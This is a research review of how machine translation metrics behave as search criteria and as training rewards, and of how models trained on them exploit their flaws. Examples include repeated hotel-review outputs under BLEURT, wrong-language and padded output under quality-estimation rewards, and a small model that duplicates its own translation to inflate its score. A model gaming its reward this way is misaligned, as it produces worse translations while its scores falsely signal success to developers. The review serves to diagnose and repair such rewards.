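The most recent figures on names come from *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), which kept the translation fixed, replaced names in the reference with other names, and checked whether the score rose. With the fewest names replaced, the score rose in 38% of cases for the largest xCOMET model and 30% for the largest MetricX-24 model. With the most names replaced, it rose in 9% and 12% of cases, respectively.

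These percentages may overstate the problem. When the fewest names were replaced, chrF scores rose by 49 points on average, which Kim and colleagues interpret as the metric rewarding the corruption. But chrF measures only character overlap, which a wrong name in the reference should normally reduce. The language model that wrote the altered references, GPT-5.5, may also have changed other words and made the references more similar to the machine translation. That would have raised the learned metrics' scores too.

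Current metrics thus seem to penalize wrong numbers far more than COMET did in 2020, but how they treat names is less certain. None of these four studies used a metric to choose among a model's samples and then counted the errors in the chosen ones, which is the check that revealed COMET's weakness. We also can't assume that metrics are accurate in general within a pool of candidates. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human ratings of individual passages. Three simple reference-based metrics, including chrF, did better than the trained ones, which surprised the organizers.

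### What raters thought of the winners

A count of wrong numbers can show that search makes one kind of error more common, but not whether the translations are worse overall. Kovacs and colleagues studied overall quality with a stronger starting model and a broader set of metrics. They drew 128 samples per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and selected among them using a dozen reference-based metrics and five QE models. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. The table shows some of the average scores across 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, which predicts an error score, and higher is better for the other metrics.

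| How the translation was chosen | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |

Each metric's score improved most when that metric was used to select the translations, but scores on other metrics improved too. Searching with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by more than half and raised the xCOMET score by 3 points. If xCOMET had been used to evaluate the search, the search would have looked successful.

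Human raters then used the MQM procedure to evaluate translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater scored all the competing translations of a passage, so a strict or lenient rater could not favor one method. Searching with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. The raters found it significantly worse in some cases, including search with MetricX for Chinese–English and with MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam.

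The losses were mostly in accuracy. On Chinese user reviews translated into English, MBR decoding with MetricX reduced the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 per passage but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. But on English user reviews translated into German, MetricX reduced accuracy errors.

One Chinese passage shows what the raters objected to. A customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. It reads smoothly, and both metrics scored it above the greedy translation. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy and gave the greedy translation none.

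Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with a metric like MetricX encourages such errors because the metric compares a candidate only with the other samples and never with the source, so a fluent mistake that many samples share will score well. This is another side effect of using samples as references. It may explain part of the damage but can't explain all of it, because the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, which uses the source and no references, also did worse than greedy decoding.

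Earlier human evaluations had found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding with one metric. Kovacs and colleagues think the results differed because the translation models did. Older models often produced clumsy sentences, so a metric that favored fluent ones improved the result. Gemini was already fluent, so there was less to gain and the metric's errors mattered more. If they are right, a metric that has improved a weak model's output may still be a dangerous reward for a strong one, and the search has to use the model the developer intends to train.

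A method that combined metrics did beat greedy decoding. For each passage, every metric ranked the 128 samples, and the method chose the sample with the best average rank. The best version of this ensemble used both learned and string-based metrics. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and the best method in five of the six language pairs. In the example above, COMET-22 and the QE model CometKiwi scored the out-of-stock translation below the greedy one, and such disagreement worsens a sample's average rank.

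Human ratings are noisy too. In the same example, reranking with CometKiwi and a two-step search with MetricX-QE and then MetricX produced almost identical translations, in which the seller reports that the item isn't ready yet. The rater gave one of them 5 penalty points for accuracy and the other none. Each translation had only one rater, so the rating of a single translation is less reliable than an average over hundreds of passages.

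### Why a related metric makes a poor referee

Researchers who optimize one metric often check the result with another, and the human ratings show that this check can fail badly. The raters judged translations chosen by MetricX-QE to be worse than greedy ones, but six other learned metrics (MetricX, two sizes of xCOMET and three versions of CometKiwi) all scored them as better. Their agreement added little evidence because they were trained on similar human ratings and often used similar underlying models.

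Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, in which the same metric, or a related one, influences a system's outputs and then evaluates them. They compared two ways of improving English–Chinese translation. When they replaced a translation model with a larger one, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had become better or worse in more than 70% of cases. When they kept the smaller model and used COMET to choose among 20 samples, agreement fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of cases COMET rose but chrF did not. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

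Using BLEURT to choose the translations distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, but less strongly. The correlation between the two metrics is 0.75 across individual translations. Human scores revealed the same distortion that chrF did. At WMT in 2024, a system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic ranking, but not according to the human raters.

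Language-model judges are not necessarily independent of each other either. Pombal and colleagues used two models built for grading text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose Chinese–English translations. Choosing with Prometheus raised the average Prometheus grade from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved the InstructScore grade, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. A developer who used Prometheus as the reward and only InstructScore to check the results would have missed these declines.

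A string-based metric such as chrF shares less with the learned metrics, but it isn't a reliable check on them because its score falls when a translation uses different words from the reference, even if they are equally correct. In the data from Kovacs and colleagues, chrF fell whenever a COMET or MetricX model chose the winner, whether or not the raters saw any harm. A fall in chrF is a reason to read the winning translations, and whether they are worse has to be judged from that reading.

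Some interference seems to be harmless. Pombal and colleagues also used QE models to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and trained a small model on each selection. Most metrics, including the string-based ones, scored these models higher than one trained on a random selection. However, each QE model favored the system trained on its own selection, which made it hard to tell which QE model had selected best.

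They also tried to correct the scores. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that no metric has influenced. It then replaces the suspect COMET scores with its predictions. This barely helped on the 2024 WMT data. For comparisons among the best systems, agreement with human raters rose from 0.678 with plain COMET to 0.685, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX alone gave about 0.65, which is worse than keeping COMET, the metric that had caused the problem.

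An ensemble of metrics loses its value for evaluating systems once developers optimize against its members, even if it works well for choosing translations. In 2025, the WMT organizers averaged five scores for most language pairs: two from language-model judges, two from reference-based metrics and one from a QE model. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the average could still favor systems that search with a metric. The organizers had included the judges partly to reduce that bias, but then learned that some teams had used the same judging method as a reward during training.

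Human raters confirmed the warning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Averaging the five automatic scores hid a disagreement on English into Egyptian Arabic, where all three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead of Gemini but both judges preferred Gemini, one of them by almost 10 points out of 100.

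## BLEURT and COMET: the same metrics used for search and for training

Researchers have used BLEURT and COMET both to guide search and to train translation models, though rarely in the same experiment. From the search results alone, a developer would have been wary of COMET because of its weakness on numbers and names and chosen BLEURT as the reward, which would have been a bad choice for English–German translation.

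### BLEURT passes the search test

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, ran one of the early human evaluations that favored MBR decoding. They trained models with 375 million parameters to translate between English and German. For every sentence in a 2021 news test set, they drew 1,000 random samples and used them as both candidates and references, which takes a million comparisons per sentence. They repeated the search with five metrics, including YiSi, which compares words by their meaning in context, and two versions of BLEURT. Professional translators then scored translations using the MQM procedure, which gives 5 penalty points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones.

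| How the translation was chosen | Penalty, English–German | Penalty, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 1.66 | 0.27 |

For English–German, both versions of BLEURT did significantly better than beam search. With v0.2, major omissions fell from 18 to 7 and major mistranslations from 70 to 58. The differences for German–English were small and not significant. BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 for English–German, so a developer who judged the translations by BLEU would have rejected ones that professionals preferred.

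The same set-up could expose a bad metric. When Freitag and colleagues reranked the English–German samples with two QE versions of COMET, translators rated the top-ranked translations 4.05 and 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Some of the translations ranked highest by QE were unrelated to the source sentence. BLEURT's good result was therefore not due to lenient raters or a pool without bad translations.

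The result depended on the starting model. With a smaller model of 93 million parameters, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered the rating from 4.31 to 3.55. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of its samples.

### How minimum risk training works

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on metrics to see what each metric would lead to. They used minimum risk training, which starts from an ordinary translation model and adjusts it to lower the expected loss over a set of candidates. For each source sentence, beam search produced 12 candidates, and the metric scored each one, in most cases against a human translation. A higher score means a lower loss:

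expected loss = Σ q(y) · loss(y), summed over the candidates y

Here q(y) is the model's probability for candidate y, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

Suppose three candidates have rescaled probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The expected score is 0.67. Training raises the share of the second and third candidates, which score above this value, and lowers the share of the first. The expected score serves as a baseline, like the group mean in GRPO. The basic version of the method has no KL penalty, unlike many reinforcement learning runs.

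Yan and colleagues trained on six metrics in six translation directions, from English into German, Chinese and Finnish, and from each of those into English. For each run, they kept the model version that scored highest on its training metric.

### Hotel reviews for every source sentence

Training on BLEURT for English–German raised BLEURT by 15% and lowered BLEU by 100%. The model had stopped translating and produced almost the same clumsy German hotel review for a large share of the test sentences, whatever their subject. The review praised the location and the staff and garbled the word for "helpful". One version appeared 689 times in a test set of 3,003 sentences, and another, differing by one capital letter, appeared 386 times.

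Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations, because they score well against any reference. BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a".

BARTScore, which scores a translation by the probability that a language model assigns to it, led to a similar collapse in five of the six directions. For German–English, the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times. COMET did not collapse in any direction. The table shows how much the scores changed from the starting model's.

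| Direction | Trained on BLEURT: BLEURT | Trained on BLEURT: BLEU | Trained on BLEURT: COMET | Trained on COMET: COMET | Trained on COMET: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15% | −100% | −435% | +13% | −15% |
| English–Chinese | +29% | −97% | −349% | +7% | −6% |
| English–Finnish | +2% | −51% | −8% | +2% | −12% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | +7% | −5% |
| Chinese–English | +2% | −7% | +12% | +16% | −7% |
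| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | +2% | −3% |

COMET could fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative.

BLEURT caused severe damage only in translation from English, and its score also kept rising longest in those runs. It peaked after 5,750 training steps for English–German and 3,500 for English–Chinese, but within 550 steps in every direction into English.

The English–German training run seemed to be going well before it collapsed, with BLEURT and COMET both rising, although BLEU fell. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) used MBR decoding with BLEURT to search 256 English–German candidates per sentence. Compared with the baseline, BLEURT rose by 7.4 points and COMET by 2.0, while BLEU fell by 1.4. This search result resembles the early part of training but gives no sign of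 the later collapse.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel reviews to the training data. They found that the English–German corpus contains many similar reviews, which makes such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT scores these sentences highly because its own training data comes partly from the same source, but they did not test this by retraining BLEURT on different data. Hotel reviews in the corpus also can't fully explain the collapse, because the English–Chinese model collapsed too and had learned from a different corpus.

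Two changes to the training prevented the collapse. One combined BLEURT with COMET or with BERTScore, which matches individual words. The other kept some of the ordinary translation loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the human translation word by word. When this loss made up 40% or 60% of the total, the learned metrics rose and BLEU stayed stable.

### Why the search gave no warning

The simplest explanation is that the hotel review was far too rare to sample. It has 29 words, and even if each had a 10% chance given the words before it, the model would produce the review once in 10^29 attempts. Freitag and colleagues drew about a million English–German samples. Yan and colleagues' training run had scored more than 100 million candidates by the time BLEURT peaked, and it had been changing the model throughout.

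If the review had been in the pool, it might well have been chosen, because the chosen English–German translations under BLEURT v0.2 averaged 0.74 against the other samples, well below the review's score against unrelated text. MBR decoding normally filters out irrelevant translations because they differ from the other samples, but this doesn't work on a sentence that scores well against any reference. A developer could check for this by adding a few fixed, unrelated sentences to every pool, though these might not include the strange wording that BLEURT scores so highly.

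This comparison assumes that the two studies used similar metrics, which isn't certain. Yan and colleagues used BLEURT-20, and neither paper makes clear whether that is the same as v0.2. A difference could matter, because the training data for v0.2 included random sentence pairs to make it score very bad translations more accurately. A metric trained that way should give a hotel review a low score when the reference is about something else. If BLEURT-20 is the same metric, the random pairs didn't have that effect.

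The studies also differ in that Freitag and colleagues used random samples as references, while Yan and colleagues used human translations. Freitag's team also had a larger translation model, trained on about 57 million examples, against 4.3 million for Yan's. The model that collapsed was closer in size to the small model on which MBR decoding with BLEURT had lowered the ratings. A developer who ran the search on that small model would have been right to worry about BLEURT, but Freitag and colleagues report nothing like a universal translation among its outputs. The developer would probably have tried to improve the samples without fixing the flaw in BLEURT.

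Studies with a closer match between search and training suggest that the collapse was not inevitable. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) used BLEURT v0.2 to choose among 256 samples per sentence, then trained the English–German model to imitate the chosen translations. After one round on 200,000 web sentences, the model's score on the 2020 version of COMET rose from 57.8 to 59.9, slightly above the 59.4 that the original model reached with MBR decoding. COMET and BLEURT were trained on the same human ratings, so the gain is weak evidence of better quality, but a model that wrote hotel reviews would have scored far worse. A model trained to imitate a fixed set of translations has little opportunity to find outputs that the search never sampled.

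Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained repeatedly on BLEURT, only for translation into English, and also found no collapse. For Japanese–English, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, but human ratings hardly changed. Across the three language pairs that people rated, the trained model covered more of the meaning in 23% of comparisons and less in 17%, with no difference in fluency.

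Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct comparison in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They ranked samples from a language model, BLOOMZ-mt, by their MBR scores under BLEURT, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the same model on pairs from that ranking. DPO raises the probability of the better sample in each pair relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. Its parameter β works like the weight of a KL penalty. The results are for Chinese–English translation.

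| Method | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| MBR, 8 samples | 61.6 | 77.6 | 13.5 |
| MBR, 32 samples | 63.4 | 78.3 | 14.3 |
| DPO, β = 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |

Training with a strong penalty did about as well as the search. With a weak penalty, BLEURT rose only about one point above the best search result, while COMET fell almost six points below the starting model. Yang and colleagues noticed that these models repeated themselves. COMET had risen during the search, so a developer using it to check the search results would have seen no problem.

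We can't attribute all of this damage to BLEURT, because DPO can harm a model without exploiting the metric. In another experiment from the same paper, on French–English, BLEU fell from 44.2 to 27.3 because the model generated too much text, and BLEURT also fell slightly. Searching against the reward could not have predicted that failure, because the reward model did not give the bad outputs higher scores.

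### Nobody has counted the wrong numbers

Training on COMET lowered BLEU somewhat in every direction but produced no universal translations. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns that a model trained on COMET can generate them, apparently referring to the experiments by Yan and colleagues, but in those experiments training on BLEURT and BARTScore led to universal translations. Newer versions of COMET also look fairly stable as rewards. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), reinforcement learning on word-level scores from xCOMET raised the English–German xCOMET score from 95.0 to 96.2 and also raised the other learned metrics, while BLEU fell from 43.1 to 42.6.

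None of this shows whether training amplified the weakness that MBR decoding had exposed in COMET. Yan and colleagues did not count wrong numbers or names, and no later study of training on COMET appears to have done so. Such errors could easily have gone unnoticed in their scores. Based on Amrhein and Sennrich's sensitivity analysis, wrong numbers in an additional 10% of sentences would have lowered the average COMET score by only about 0.007. BLEU would also have changed little, because the rest of each sentence could stay the same.

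The effect may be small, because Yan and colleagues used human references and beam search candidates, which are both less likely to contain wrong numbers than random samples are. But even a small error rate can grow if the wording that tends to accompany wrong numbers scores well. Counting the wrong numbers would settle the question and take little work, since Yan and colleagues have released their training code.

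So far, COMET's good record in training shows only that it avoided one conspicuous kind of failure. Yan and colleagues warn that metrics may share flaws that none of them reveals. A developer who saw only the two sets of training curves would have no reason to suspect that COMET penalizes wrong years too little.

### When search overfits more than training

Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, used the same metrics for search and reinforcement learning on the same starting model. They tried BLEU, COMET and a QE version, COMET-QE. For search, they drew 100 candidates per sentence and used MBR decoding with the first two metrics and reranking with COMET-QE. For training, they used PPO. These are some of their English–German results:

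| Method | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.5 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| MBR with COMET | 33.6 | 88.0 | 47.9 | 76.5 |
| PPO on COMET | 35.9 | 86.7 | 44.1 | 75.7 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 31.5 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
| PPO on COMET-QE | 36.0 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that the two search methods overfitted more than PPO did. Search raised the chosen metric further but lowered BLEU, whereas PPO improved both. However, the ratings collected by Freitag and colleagues show that a fall in BLEU is poor evidence of worse translation, and BLEURT was higher after MBR decoding with COMET than after PPO. The evidence against reranking is stronger for English–French, where reranking with COMET-QE lowered BLEU from 35.6 to 30.0 and BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2. PPO on the same metric raised BLEU slightly and left BLEURT unchanged. The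 study had no human ratings to settle disagreements between the metrics.

Some of the translations that search selected were clearly bad, though. MBR decoding with COMET turned a short headline about Croatia letting refugees through into the same German sentence repeated several times. When Ramos and colleagues applied MBR decoding to a model already trained with PPO on COMET-QE, it produced one clean translation of the headline. A developer who had seen the repetition in the search would have expected PPO to make it common, but in these runs it apparently didn't.

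That may be because PPO raised the metrics less than search did. It raised COMET-QE by 2.7 points for English–German, while reranking raised it by 11.8. The gains in COMET were 1.2 points with PPO and 2.5 with MBR decoding. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether search or training would do more damage for the same gain in reward. Yang and colleagues got repetitive translations from training once they weakened the penalty, but they used a different metric and model. It is unknown whether a longer PPO run on COMET would also have led the model to repeat headlines.

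## Quality-estimation rewards: errors visible in early samples that training multiplied

Ramos and colleagues used a QE version of COMET as the reward in their PPO runs without obvious harm. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on closely related metrics, and in most of their settings the reward kept rising after translation quality had begun to fall. The models had learned to produce translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language. Translation models occasionally make both mistakes before this training, so inference-time search might have revealed the problem.

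### Training on the winners of a search

He and colleagues used RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed in a paper of the same name. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 source sentences.
2. Sample eight translations of each from the current model.
3. Score them with the QE model and keep the best of each eight.
4. Fine-tune the model on the 1,024 winners, then start again with the updated model.

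They ran 10 rounds with LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and 20 with NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model that covers 200 languages. Both models had already undergone standard supervised training on human translations.

The first round begins with a best-of-8 search on the starting model, so developers can run the test with almost no extra work by reading the samples it selects before fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues similarly note that developers can monitor the training data for reward hacking because it consists of selected samples.

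Repeated selection can make a rare error common within a few rounds. Suppose each round keeps the best of eight samples, and an error that starts in a share p of samples always beats correct translations. If fine-tuning reproduces the error exactly as often as it appeared among the winners, its share after t rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^(8^t). An error that starts at 0.1% then reaches 0.8%, 6%, 40% and 98% in four rounds. Real fine-tuning reproduces the winners less faithfully, so the growth is slower, but an error can still stay rare for a while and then spread quickly. He and colleagues observed this pattern in length and language errors, which were uncommon in the early and middle phases of training and surged late.

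### Why the QE model preferred the errors

One example is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE-DA, a QE model trained on human quality ratings, gave a correct English translation a score of 2.84. A translation that added five pieces of advice, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English.

The German score is less surprising because a QE model's input doesn't specify which language the user asked for. The model therefore can't detect that a good German translation of a Chinese sentence is in the wrong language, and may score it higher than a clumsy English one.

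Giving COMET a reference in the right language only partly prevents it from rewarding translations in the wrong one. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* describes an experiment with a system that had translated the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Using Russian references, COMET gave the Russian translations an average score of 0.853, the Ukrainian ones 0.797 and the Chinese ones 0.536. Fluent but unrelated Russian sentences averaged 0.463. Finding this problem did not require training a translation model. The paper recommends using language identification software to detect output in the wrong language and setting its score to zero.

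### The worst run

In the main results, the damage was greatest when He and colleagues trained NLLB on COMET-QE-DA with little parallel data. One model learned four translation directions at once, both ways between English and Ukrainian and between Ukrainian and Czech. The last column for each metric shows a run with the repaired reward.

| Direction | BLEURT: start | BLEURT: trained | BLEURT: repaired | COMET: start | COMET: trained | COMET: repaired |
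|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

Average BLEURT fell by 18 points while average COMET rose by 2.4. BLEURT's collapse when used as a reward makes its scores questionable, but chrF also fell, from 39.5 to 20.7. He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors. They suspect that COMET failed to detect these errors because it resembles the QE model that served as the reward.

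COMET scores fell in two of the four directions. The average rose mostly because of Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET gave the broken model a higher score than the repaired one. A developer who looked at each direction separately would have seen a warning for Ukrainian–English, but would have mistaken the Czech–Ukrainian result for a great success.

The result also depended on the starting model. When LLaMA-2-7B was trained on the same languages with the same reward, its average BLEURT rose from 58.6 to 69.6, and repairing the reward made no real difference. Switching to UniTE-MUP, a QE model from a different family, did not help NLLB, whose average BLEURT fell even further, to 39.4.

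Ramos and colleagues may have avoided such errors because their PPO runs generated translations with beam search, which probably drifts into another language less often than random sampling does. They also worked only with language pairs that have plentiful parallel data.

### Keeping the errors out of the selection

He and colleagues repaired the reward by giving a translation a score of minus infinity if language identification software detects the wrong language, or if the ratio of its length to the source's falls outside a set range. Since RAFT picks only the best of eight translations, it won't select one with this score while an acceptable one is available.

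The length rule would reject about half of the human translations used for the earlier fine-tuning, because its range for each translation direction covers only the most common half of their length ratios. This does little harm when there are eight candidates to choose from, but a reward that applied the rule to every output would penalize many good translations.

With the repair, BLEURT rose steadily during training in all four settings that used COMET-QE-DA. Professional translators rated the repaired LLaMA model's translations as better than or equal to the starting model's in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. They did not rate the low-resource languages, where the worst damage had occurred.

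The rules cover only the two errors that someone had noticed. He et al. acknowledge that the rules do not catch hallucinations, which are fluent content with no basis in the source. When NLLB was trained on the high-resource languages with UniTE-MUP as the reward, its BLEURT score fell from 61.2 to 60.5 even with the rules in place, perhaps because of errors that neither rule detects.

### Reinforcement learning on MetricX

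Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Mending the Holes*, with a newer metric and GRPO. They wanted to improve translation for languages with little parallel data, so they needed a reward that works without reference translations. They chose MetricX-24 in its QE mode and used it to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual language model, on 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 translation directions. They reversed the metric's sign, so 0 is a perfect score and −25 the worst.

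Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, had tried to make this metric robust by creating synthetic examples of six kinds of bad translation: empty text, gibberish, fluent but unrelated text, omissions, duplication and missing punctuation. None of the examples was in the wrong language, as even the unrelated sentences were in the language requested.

The table shows how LLaMAX changed under three versions of the reward. spBLEU measures how much a translation's word pieces overlap with those of a reference translation. The spBLEU scores are averages over translation into and out of seven languages.

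| Model | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 |
| Trained on MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Trained on MetricX with a language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| Trained on the full repaired reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | – |

Liu and colleagues print several bad outputs with their scores. For a French sentence that the model should have translated into German, an Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase scored −0.37. They don't print scores for correct translations of these sentences, so unlike the whisky example, these examples don't show that the bad outputs ranked higher. But the maximum score is 0, so a correct translation could have scored at most 0.37 points higher than either output.

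The language check fixed the language problem but left spBLEU more than 4 points below the starting model. Liu and colleagues blame padding. Average length neither confirms nor rules this out, because the starting model's outputs were even longer on average. A few runaway outputs may have raised that average, while the trained model may have padded many translations slightly.

xCOMET would have been a misleading referee at this point. Even with wrong-language outputs set to the minimum score, it averaged 71.9 for the model trained with only the language check and 71.3 for the model trained on the full reward. Both were well above the starting model. Someone who trusted xCOMET would have stopped after the first repair.

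### The repaired reward

The full reward adds a measure of how well the words of the source and the translation match:

reward = −25 if the output is in the wrong language; otherwise MetricX score + 20 · F1

To compute F1, the method uses an embedding model to represent each word as a vector, then pairs words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Padding the translation lowers precision, and omitting source content lowers recall.

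Suppose a ten-word source and its ten-word translation match word for word. F1 is 1, which adds 20 points. If the model appends ten words that correspond to nothing in the source, precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, so the translation loses 6.7 points. The padded outputs that Liu and colleagues print have MetricX scores from −3.70 to −0.29, so even a perfect MetricX score would not make up for this loss.

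Word matching creates another exploit, because a word copied from the source matches itself. The language check therefore also has to catch text that mixes two languages. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary language identification often missed such text, so they added a second program that finds and masks the foreign segments before the language check and word matching.

They chose the weight of 20 by trial. On validation data, spBLEU was 12.9 with no word matching. A weight of 5 gave most of the gain, raising the score to 18.3. The score reached 19.7 with a weight of 20 but fell to 16.7 at 25.

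### What a search before training would have shown

Neither He and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested the reward by searching with it before training, so we can only infer in hindsight what they would have found. For wrong-language outputs, the inference is fairly secure, because 100 random outputs from the starting LLaMAX would have included seven or eight in the wrong language on average.

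Finding wrong-language outputs among the winners would show only that the error exists. To learn whether MetricX tends to score them higher, a developer has to compare their share of the winners with their share of the whole pool. If MetricX scores were unrelated to language and everything correlated with it, about 7.67% of winners would be in the wrong language, regardless of the number of samples. If wrong-language outputs always scored highest, their share could reach 47% for best-of-8 and 92% for best-of-32. Those ceilings assume that the errors are spread evenly, but the starting model used the wrong language in about 17% of translations into Swahili and only 0.3% of those into English.

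Training raised the rate of wrong-language outputs twelvefold. By the Price equation, reinforcement can do this only if such outputs tend to earn above-average rewards. The highest-reward samples in a search would therefore very likely have contained a disproportionate number of them. A plausible reason is that the model writes better Portuguese than Xhosa, and a reward that ignores the requested language gives the better writing a higher score. If so, a search limited to widely spoken languages would have understated the danger.

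The form of the error may still have changed during training. Liu and colleagues report that training on a QE reward can lead a model to repeat the source sentence, which the QE model scores as perfect. Samples from the starting model might have contained Portuguese instead of Spanish. Checking that the output is in the target language catches both errors, but a rule written only for confusion between related languages would not have penalized copying.

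Suppose 0.1% of samples from the models in He and colleagues were in the wrong language, and these samples always won. The first round would then have had about eight of them among its 1,024 winners, compared with one if the reward neither favored nor penalized them. A person who read 100 winners would have missed all of them 45% of the time. Language identification software could have checked all 1,024 in moments if the developer had thought to run it. The developer could plausibly have thought of this, since *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes answers in the wrong language as a common failure of language models that translate. It also found that heavily garbled prompts made the failure more frequent for every model and language pair, so a search should use the same prompts as training.

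A reward that did use references failed in a similar way. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Chinese, with BLEURT plus a readability score as the reward. Training raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. With a penalty for such outputs, the share fell to 1.2%. Here too, the error was common enough at the start for a few dozen samples to reveal it.

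In the combined reward that Ichihara and colleagues used, the readability score varied more between samples than BLEURT did, so it dominated the sum. When they put the two scores on an equal scale before adding them, only 5.6% of outputs were not in Chinese, even without the penalty. A search that ranks outputs by the plain sum could therefore show a problem that would not occur in a training run that rescales the scores, or miss a problem in the opposite case.

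All these cases became known because training went wrong, so they may make search look more reliable than it is. A fair assessment would also count flaws that appear in search but that training does not multiply. Missing punctuation might be one. In about 18% of the pairs tested by Juraska and colleagues, MetricX-24 failed to score the properly punctuated version higher, but Liu and colleagues do not list lost punctuation among the failures they saw.

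### The model that supplied its own reference

One exploit appeared in only one of the models. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on a QE reward alone. It learned to write a translation, add a label such as "Chinese translation:", and repeat the translation. By the end of training, it did this in every output.

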